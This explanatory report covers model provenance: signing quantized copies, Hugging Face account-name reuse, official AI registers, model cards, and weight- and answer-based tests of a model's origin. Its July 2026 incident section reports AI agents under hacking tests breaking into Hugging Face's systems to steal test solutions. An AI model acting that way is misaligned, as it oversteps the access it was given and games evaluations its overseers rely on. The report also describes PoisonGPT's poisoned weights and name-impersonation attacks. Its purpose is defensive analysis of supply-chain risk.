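Many people who run open-weight models on their own machines use a quantized copy, often made by a volunteer, instead of the files the maker released. Quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its files' hashes, so the maker's signature does not apply to the new version. CoSAI therefore wants whoever makes a new version to sign it.

That signature shows who made the copy, but not that the copy came from the maker's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a dishonest volunteer's signature on a sabotaged copy is just as valid as an honest volunteer's signature. A better check would be to repeat the conversion from the signed original and see whether the result is identical. This works well for ordinary software. More than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, come out the same when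 someone rebuilds them.

Quantized models are harder to reproduce because of rounding. The software divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy in each block. During the search it often computes *a* × *b* + *c*, which some processors do in one step and others in two, rounding after each. The tiny difference occasionally changes which scale the software picks. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with default settings, three of four formats gave different files. Changing one setting when building the software made all four match, and there was no measurable loss of quality in the one model and format they checked for quality.

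Someone repeating a conversion therefore needs to know how the volunteer's software was set up. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running models at home. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough to meet Liu and Tsai's standard for repeating the conversion, although the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available for up to 148 of them.

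The result was zero partly because GGUF has no field for the missing information, so no file could have passed on its own. A checker can still try to guess it. Liu and Tsai tested eight files from four repositories by one volunteer and reproduced only one using the information on the model cards. After they supplied two missing details, the build setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right combination. The volunteer also has to publish the calibration data. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of numbers).

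A near match is not enough to show that a copy hasn't been tampered with. In tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and the statistical test missed a targeted change altogether. An exact match shows that the conversion was faithful, but the original could still be malicious.

The missing details would fit in a few lines of text, so this part of the problem looks fixable. Fine-tuned copies are harder to check, because repeating the training would require the data, similar hardware and a lot of money, and might still produce slightly different weights. Users normally have to trust the fine-tuner about which model was used as the starting point.

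### PoisonGPT and the name to expect

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, which was developing a product to prove where models come from, showed how easily an altered model could pass for a genuine one. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe changing a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The altered model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that the uploader was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but no warning that the model would give false information.

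In an earlier post on model signing, Google said signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail the check or lead back to the attacker. This is true but incomplete. If EleutherAI had signed the original and the impostor had copied that signature, the hashes would not have matched. If the impostor had signed the altered files with their own account, the check would have succeeded and shown that account, so only a user who expected a different one would have noticed anything wrong.

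Kliukovkin argues that software for running models should refuse to start a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace the files can just as easily delete the signature. This is sensible for a company that runs only models from makers that sign them. For everyone else, the rule would probably exclude much of what the hubs offer, because unsigned models are still common.

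Many users will not check the files they download. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* says that signing files does not make the software supply chain more secure if nobody verifies the signatures. According to Kliukovkin, operators who download models to serve still have to set up the check by hand, and a proposal to build it into KServe, a widely used system for running models, was still under review in July 2026.

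Those who do check need to know in advance which account should have signed, and they need to get that name from somewhere other than the page that offers the files. Someone who had overlooked the missing "h" might well have copied the expected account from the same fake page, and the tool would have reported success. IBM's users can find the account name in IBM's documentation, but a small maker may have no website apart from its page on the hub.

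## Looking a model up in hubs and official registers

A user who doesn't know which account should have signed a model can look the model up in a list. Hubs keep the most useful lists because they also distribute the files. Some governments keep lists too, mostly to find out who is developing AI and how to reach them. An entry helps the user more if someone has checked it and if it identifies one particular set of files.

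### What a page on Hugging Face shows

The hospital finds Alder-70B on Hugging Face under the name AlderLabs/Alder-70B. The part before the slash is the name of the account that published the model. No two accounts can share a name at the same time, but anyone can register an available name, including that of a company they have nothing to do with. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, an entry in a database of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who registered a company's name this way. Employees found the account, believed it was official and joined it.

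Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified after confirming that the account belongs to the organisation it names. The researcher's account had no mark. A missing mark is a reason to look further, but plenty of genuine small makers don't have one. The mark applies to the whole account, so it is not a judgement on any particular model.

Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI offered a supposed privacy filter that was really a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that it reached 244,000 downloads and briefly topped the hub's rankings before it was removed. Download counts can be inflated because they measure requests for files, and anyone can write a program that sends thousands of requests.

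The commit identifier, Git's hash of a saved version, is more useful. Each model on Hugging Face sits in a Git repository. The hub stores large weight files separately, but the repository contains a small pointer to each one with its SHA-256 hash, so the identifier covers the weights too. If the hospital's software requests Alder-70B by name alone, it gets the newest version, but with a full commit identifier it gets that specific version, regardless of later uploads. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* also lists a command that verifies the checksums of a downloaded repository. This detects damaged files, but the hospital still needs other evidence that the AlderLabs account belongs to Alder Labs.

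Hugging Face also scans for malware, because some older formats for storing weights can contain program code that runs when someone loads the model and can take over the computer. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time someone uploads a new version, and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe one. A missing badge doesn't mean a file is safe, because the scan may be pending or may have failed. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a second scanner, from the security company JFrog, which analyses any code it finds inside a model, because such code is not always malicious. Cisco, a networking and security company, has announced that it will scan every public file on the hub with an updated version of the main scanner.

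These scans are useful, but they did not keep the fake OpenAI repository out of the rankings. They also look only for harmful code. PoisonGPT's false answer about the Moon came from altered weights and involved no harmful code, so a malware scan would very probably have missed it.

Hugging Face promises very little about the models it hosts. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) provide all content "as is", and users download it at their own risk. Uploaders are solely responsible for what they post and must not post anything misleading. Hugging Face limits its liability to $50 for free services and, for paid services, to whatever the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Neither limit applies to fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records an update in May 2026 that still makes uploaders solely responsible.

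Terms like these are normal for a website that hosts strangers' files for free, and a hub that guaranteed every upload would have to reject most of them. But they mean that Hugging Face doesn't select its models the way a publisher would, and it has little to lose if one of them is bad.

### Names that change hands

A familiar account name doesn't prove that the original organisation uploaded a model, because names can be reused. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register that name and upload a different model under the old model's name, and other people's software could download it.

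If Alder Labs deletes its account, software that requests AlderLabs/Alder-70B gets an error, so somebody may notice. A takeover by another company can be more dangerous. If Alder Labs moves its models to the buyer's account before deleting its own, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the hospital's software keeps working. If a stranger then registers "AlderLabs" and uploads another model called Alder-70B, the redirect stops and the hospital's software downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

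Unit 42 found abandoned names in thousands of open-source projects and in the model catalogues of two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered one such name from each catalogue and uploaded a harmless demonstration model that opened a connection back to the researchers. Both services ran the model. A green tick beside a model in Google's catalogue meant Google had verified that the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily have thought Google had checked who made it. Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, also listed models with names that could be reused.

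After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks customers from deploying them. This removes most of the risk, but someone could register an abandoned name between two scans, and the next scan might then miss it. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no comparable change by either and concludes that the risk still exists.

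GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, has a partial remedy. When an organisation changes its name, others can take the old one. But GitHub's *Renaming an organization* says that the site permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name in some cases, such as when people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the change. Hugging Face could go further and retire every name ever used to publish a model. Some newcomers would have to choose another name, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

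In the meantime, Unit 42 recommends requesting models by commit identifier or keeping a private copy. If a stranger took over the AlderLabs account, the old commit would be missing from the new repository, so the hospital's download would fail instead of loading the stranger's model.

A hub can also identify a model by its hash. Civitai, a hub mainly for image models, does this with SHA-256, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. After Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, its users uploaded many of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and visitors could not tell from the page what the models were for. Someone with Civitai's list of hashes could recognise an exact copy under any name, but a copy with even one bit changed would not match.

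### The break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test solutions.

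Anyone who had downloaded a model that week needed to know whether the agents had altered it. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and said it had verified that its own published software was clean. The statement about models is weaker. Finding no evidence is reassuring if the search was thorough, but comparing every stored model with a trustworthy record would be a stronger check.

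According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later said that the agents were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July and had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. Dubach rightly warns against merging these statements, because being able to change something is different from changing it. It is also unclear from the summary whether the write permissions extended to hosted models. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to touch hosted models, but a future intruder might.

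Whether anyone could detect an altered model would depend on how the intruder altered it. An intruder who used the normal upload route would leave a new commit in the model's history, where the maker might see it. Someone who replaced the stored weights directly would leave the history intact, but the file would no longer match the hash in its pointer, and a user who compared them would notice. If the intruder controlled enough of the hub to change the file, the pointer and the history together, a user could detect the change only by checking the model against a record from outside the hub, such as the maker's signature or a commit identifier that the hospital had written down before 11 July.

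Many users have no such record. Someone who first downloaded an unsigned model in August, from a maker with no website of its own, had nothing independent to compare it with. An outside organisation could help by keeping dated copies of the hub's hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of a hundred million files would fit in about 3 gigabytes, which is smaller than many single models.

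### Three official registers

Unlike a hub, a government can fine someone for a false entry. The European Union, China and New York State have each created an AI register, and each covers different things.

| Register | What the entry describes | Who checks it | How it identifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database for high-risk systems | A system, its purpose and its provider | The provider enters it; national authorities can inspect later | Trade name and any other unambiguous reference |
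| China's filing system | A generative AI service open to the public | Provincial and national regulators, before launch | Model name and filing number |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer, its owners and its contacts | A state office receives the filing | Models have no entry of their own |

None of the three requires a hash.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system counts as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling most such systems, the provider has to register them in an EU database, giving its own details, a short description of how the system works, the countries where it is on sale and a declaration that it complies with the Act. For most purposes, the provider assesses that compliance itself. The public can read the entries, apart from those for policing, migration and border control. The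 provider also has to give the system's trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that helps to trace it. A hash would be ideal, but the provider can choose something else.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes that require registration and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the hospital may find nothing useful in the database. It lists finished systems, so Alder-70B would have no entry of its own, and drafting discharge letters is probably not one of the sensitive purposes that require registration. An earlier draft of the Act would have put the models themselves in a public database. The final version instead requires makers of models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission,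 which must publish a list of those models.

China's regulators look much more closely. Under rules from 2023, a company must file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before opening it to the public. The company tests the service and sends the results, along with information about its training data and the words it blocks, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable. Much of this concerns political content, so an approved filing mainly shows that a service met the government's rules on what it may say, and is weak evidence that it would, for example, summarise a patient's notes correctly.

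In China, apps built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number, so users can look up which company is responsible for it. But the filing number doesn't depend on the model's weights. If the company behind an app quietly switched to a cheaper model, it could keep displaying the old number, and the public list wouldn't reveal the switch.

New York has opened registration for companies that are large frontier developers, before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These companies have annual revenue above $500 million and train the most powerful models. A buyer could use such a register to confirm that a developer exists and find out whom to contact. The Act separately requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Alder Labs, if it is a small company,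 would have no entry, and neither would a host that merely runs its models.

### The case for a national register

The best-known argument for registering the models themselves comes from Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They start from the fact that governments knew about large models only what the companies chose to disclose. Officials could not tell who was building more powerful ones or who would have access to them. Hadfield and colleagues propose a remedy in three parts:

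1. Each government opens a register for models above a certain size and level of capability, set slightly above GPT-4.
2. Developers have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence. They keep the weights and the data. Those who deceive the register face substantial penalties, including removal from it.
3. Using an unregistered model that should be on the register becomes illegal, for customers as well as developers.

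The third part would help buyers most, because every customer would have a reason to ask the developer for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to company registration, which helps people confirm that a firm they deal with is genuine. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposes a fuller version of the idea, in which developers would report each qualifying model before releasing it to the public. The entry would combine ordinary commercial information with information relevant to safety.

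An obvious objection is the burden of registration. It looks manageable for developers, since the rule covers only large models and requires descriptions that a competent developer should already have, but it could be heavier for everyone else. If a foreign maker of an open-weight model declined to register it, the hospital would have to stop using the model, even if the files were genuine and the model worked well. The threshold would also need regular revision, because few models were more capable than GPT-4 in 2023 and a great many are now.

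Developers will also worry about their secrets. Hadfield and colleagues answer that the register would be confidential and highly secure, unlike the public database in the EU's draft. They accept that some information should be public, but want to protect commercial details. Their assurance about security has become harder to rely on since July 2026, because a register describing how every leading company trains its models would attract far more determined intruders than a set of test answers would. The secrecy also makes the register less useful to buyers, who could learn that a model was on it but not what the developer had said about the model.

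A hash would ease this conflict, although Hadfield and colleagues don't include one among the required disclosures. The register could publish a hash of each model's weights and keep the rest confidential, since nobody can work out the weights from the hash. Users of an open-weight model could then check their copy against the register. Customers of an API still could not check what the host was running, but an inspector with access to the host's files could confirm that they matched the registered model.

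People may also mistake registration for approval. Hadfield and colleagues present it as a first step that need not come with any other requirements, so an entry would be no evidence that a model was safe or even that its description was accurate. They still expect registration to separate the "good guys" from developers who deserve closer scrutiny. It would do this poorly, because a dishonest developer can register too, and officials can pursue one who doesn't only if they find out about the model some other way. Clear rules on advertising would reduce the confusion. American law already forbids securities brokers, one of the groups Hadfield and colleagues cite as a precedent, from presenting their registration as a government endorsement.

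Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. New York's register follows this approach by listing developers, so it doesn't need a rule for which model updates, such as those to GPT-4o, require a new entry. But a buyer who knows only that OpenAI is on the register still can't tell which version a test result refers to. A government could register each developer once and have it add a line with a date and a hash for every release.

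### An entry that software can read

Companies already have suitable formats for such a line. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX followed in 2024.

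An entry for the hospital's model might contain the following:

| Field | Content | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Component | AlderLabs/Alder-70B, with the full commit identifier | Yes, on the hub |
| Hashes | The SHA-256 value of each file | Yes, from its own copy |
| Supplier | Alder Labs | Partly, through a signature |
| Derived from | Alder Labs's base model, with its own identifier | Not from the files' hashes |
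| Trained on | Names and versions of the medical datasets | No |
| Limitations | Not tested on children's records | Only by testing |

A bill of materials is mostly the hospital's claim sheet in a standard form, and its main benefit is speed. Suppose Alder Labs discovers in June that the release of 3 March misreads doses written in micrograms. If the hospital has a bill of materials for each of its systems, a program can search them for the release's hashes and find every system that uses it, including one that a supplier installed under another name. Without those records, someone has to phone the suppliers and ask.

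A file can follow either format and still contain false information. It can also omit the hashes or the training data, because both formats leave many fields optional. A host can even supply an accurate list for a model that it no longer runs. A hospital that buys a model can require hashes in its contract, but it has to rely on what Alder Labs chose to write about the model's origin and training data.

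## Reading the maker's account and testing claims of origin

A bill of materials has a field for the training data but no room to explain how the maker tested the model or what tends to go wrong with it. For that, the hospital has to read the model card, the document Alder Labs publishes with its model. Readers have to trust the maker on most of the card's claims, but outsiders can sometimes test the claim about the model's origin without the maker's help.

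### What a card is for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, so a card was to report results separately for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections they suggested. The first gives the model's version, release date, licence and a contact, and others cover the training data, the test data and how the maker measured performance. Their two sample cards described a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

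Those programs each did one job. A model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions is much harder to describe on a few pages, and a vague card is easy to write. Suppose Alder Labs's card contains these lines:

| On the card | What the hospital still needs to know |
|---|---|
| "Alder-70B" | Which release, and which files? |
| "Trained on public and licensed medical text" | Which datasets, up to what date, and did they include the test questions? |
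| "91% on a medical exam" | At how many bits, with what prompt, in how many attempts, and who ran the test? |
| "May produce inaccurate output" | What kind of error, how often, and in what kind of letter? |

On Hugging Face, the model card is a text file in the same repository as the weights, so one commit identifier covers both. The hospital should save the card from the commit it downloaded, because Alder Labs can later rewrite the card without changing the weights, or upload new weights and leave the old test results in the card.

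The last line in the table is a disclaimer, which protects Alder Labs more than it helps the hospital. A specific warning such as "Misreads doses written in micrograms" would be far more useful.

### How much the cards contain

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43 per cent) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A keyword search for the usual sections found something about training in 74.3 per cent of cards, limitations in 17.4 per cent and evaluation in 15.4 per cent. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 47 per cent had an evaluation section. These figures are generous, since a single sentence can count as a section.

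Liang and colleagues also wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took only about 40 minutes to write. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of similar models left alone, so a basic card may attract users. As outsiders, though, they could not have described training data that the makers had kept private.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but their quality was very uneven. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials from 97,940 Hugging Face repositories. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the information that should have come from model cards was among the least complete.

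Large companies are not reliably better at disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, mostly concerning their flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently, and the companies could then dispute the scores. The average was 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14.

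The average in 2024 was 58, but much of the apparent fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, several became stricter, and Chinese companies joined the list. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used for its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025.

Several of the detailed results bear directly on the claim sheet:

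- Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs was derived from.
- Six had no published rules for version names and retirement dates, although all 13 kept a change log.
- Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.
- None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

The overlap matters because a model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. A buyer who sees "91% on a medical exam" can't tell how much of the score comes from memorization. The index also awards points for disclosing information without checking whether it is true, so even IBM's score of 95 measures only openness.

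### What makers must publish

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for makers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form where makers give the model's name, the models it was derived from and evidence of authenticity, such as a hash for downloadable files or the address of an endpoint.

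Regulators can request the form, and some of its contents are for companies that build products on the model, but the public may never see it. The code only encourages makers to consider publishing the information. The Act, however, requires every maker of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The summary covers the main sources, including the websites that supplied the most data, but it is too general to show whether a particular test question was in the training data.

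The hospital might qualify for the form if it builds its own letter-drafting tool. But the Act exempts makers from this documentation duty if they release the model under a free and open licence, unless it poses systemic risk. Alder Labs might therefore have to give the hospital less documentation than a company selling access to a closed model would, but it would still have to publish the training summary.

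The code's safety chapter also requires makers of models with systemic risk to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside reviewers sometimes examine the full reports.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, the public report on a new frontier model must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a hash or details of the training data, though another California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems. Senate Bill 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would not normally cover an inflated exam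 score, which would fall under ordinary consumer law.

### A host that repeats the card

When a host offers someone else's model, the host's page often repeats the maker's claims. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) is the page for an endpoint running a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The description begins as if Moonshot were writing ("we built it as a thinking agent") and calls the model "the most capable open-source thinking model". Further down, NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model and links to Moonshot's card on Hugging Face.

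The notice is honest and useful. A reader who stopped before it could easily think that NVIDIA had built the model, or at least checked the claims. The page reproduces Moonshot's long table of test scores, with no sign that NVIDIA repeated the tests. It lists the collection method for both training and testing data as "Undisclosed".

NVIDIA's page gives the version as "Kimi K2 Thinking v1.0" without a commit identifier or a hash, so it does not establish which files NVIDIA's endpoint runs. The linked card can also change after NVIDIA has copied from it. For the claim sheet, the page is good evidence that NVIDIA offers a service under this name, but the properties line still depends on Moonshot's account. NVIDIA advises developers to check for themselves that the model meets their industry's requirements.

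### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Even a correct test score can belong to a different model from the one released. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta noted in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which had different weights from the Maverick that people could download.

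Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version wrote much longer answers and used many more emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge for themselves, and changed its rules. It also added the released version, which entered at around 32nd place.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. It added that developers could now adapt the open version to their own needs. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and blamed reports of uneven quality on hosts that had not yet set the models up properly. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the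 Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

Meta disclosed that the tested version was different, but even a careful reader of the announcement could not learn how different, and nobody outside Meta could download that version to find out. It is useful to ask whether the files available for download produced a given score, and in Meta's case they had not.

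### What "trained from scratch" means

Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights instead of somebody else's. Whether a maker did this matters to a buyer because a fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's faults and licence terms. Fine-tuning also costs far less, so a company that secretly fine-tuned a rival's model has shown much less skill than it claims.

Hub pages often don't help establish a model's origin. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of models on the hub had no documented parent. Repeating the training would be the most direct check, but it is expensive and usually impossible without the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included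 the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Researchers therefore look for traces that one model has left in another. With both sets of weights, they can often find very strong evidence.

### Comparing weights, worked through

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's hidden units to test whether two models were trained from separate starts. Hidden units are small computing elements, thousands to a layer. Swapping units 3 and 8 along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up where, and further training changes the units but leaves them in place. A fine-tuned model and its parent should therefore have similar units in the same positions, but there is no reason to expect this of two models with separate starts.

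The test works like this:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Write down the order in which the second model's units appear, and measure how close it is to 1, 2, 3 and so on, using a rank correlation.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an order at least that close. This is the p-value.
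5. Repeat for every layer and combine the results.

If a layer has five units and the second model is a fine-tuned copy, the order will probably be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which has a correlation of 1. Only one of the 120 possible orders has this correlation, so the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. For an unrelated model, the order might be 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The differences from the original positions are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3. About a third of all orders have a correlation at least this high, so this is no evidence of copying.

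Real layers are much larger. Llama-7B has 32 layers of about 11,000 units each. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with this design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. Every related pair had a p-value too small for the computer to store as an ordinary number, even one whose newer model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. The p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60.

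For unrelated models the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags one pair in a hundred. Among the 141 unrelated pairs, that would be one or two. But the related pairs had p-values so small that a checker could set the threshold at one in a billion and still catch them all.

When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test also correctly identified them as independent, despite their similar training.

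Someone can hide a copy from this version of the test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for such cases. It pairs the units twice, using two sets of internal signals that any shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. The second version still identified a fine-tuned Llama 2 after they retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs behaved much like valid p-values.

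Bin Adil and Aamir describe a faster tool for everyday use. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models in about two minutes, without special hardware. In their main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models they scored and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. They examined two harder cases separately, and the tool found no match for one of them, a model built by adding layers to an existing one. The results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the comparisons were independent, a tool with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent could still raise none in a test of this size, and on a hub with 2.9 million models that rate could mean many false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir reasonably describe a match only as "statistically consistent" with derivation.

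The hospital could run this tool on Alder-70B. A strong match with another company's model would contradict Alder Labs's claim to have started from its own base. Finding no match would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the parent might not be among the 37.

Better statistics also won't enable weight tests to detect distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model starts with random weights, so the tests treat the two as unrelated, and the company can truthfully say it trained the model from scratch. Even when a test finds a match, the match doesn't show who copied whom. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents another weight-based test, warns that its scores don't establish ownership, the direction of descent or wrongdoing, and recommends combining them with release records and human review.

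### Comparing answers

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the checker has to work from the model's answers. Raw similarity between answers is a poor guide to origin, because even unrelated language models give many of the same answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore use unrelated models as controls.

Suppose a checker sends 1,000 short, unpredictable prompts to each model and records the next word, and the suspect agrees with its alleged parent 600 times. If the closest control agrees with the suspect 590 times, the 600 matches are very weak evidence that the suspect was derived from the parent. If the closest control agrees only 450 times, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. On collections of over 600 models, Nikolić and colleagues identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models,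 and 90 to 95 per cent of their accusations were correct. Having 5 to 10 per cent of accusations wrong is tolerable for deciding where to look more closely, but too many for a lawsuit. All the models had at most 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model derives from another by asking multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy descends from which by looking for shared errors. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions the gap was much smaller, with the fine-tuned version matching on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

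Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. If a checker screened 10,000 models, of which 100 were secret copies, the test would find about 88 copies but also flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would not be copies. A positive result is much more reliable when there is already reason to suspect a particular model. The method also assumes that the suspect model's owner hasn't tried to recognise the questions and change the answers.

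A checker with many possible parent models to consider can narrow them to a shortlist. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of candidates and limits how often it leaves out a true relative. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

### Reflection 70B

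In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-weight model. He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to notice and correct its own mistakes. People who downloaded it could not reproduce the advertised scores, and some who compared the weights concluded that it came from the older Llama 3. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong. Users of a hosted version then found signs that its answers were coming from Anthropic's Claude.

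Shumer apologised within a week. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account of what had happened, along with the weights, data and test code. He denied ever serving Claude under Reflection's name, and said that a bug in the test code had inflated some of the original scores.

Comparing the weights cast doubt on Reflection's stated parent model, but only new tests cast doubt on its scores, and neither check could show what the hosted version had been running. Bin Adil and Aamir oversimplify when they credit the comparison with showing that Reflection's claims did not hold up.

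### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. For each model, the group measured how widely the weights spread around their average in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, according to the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

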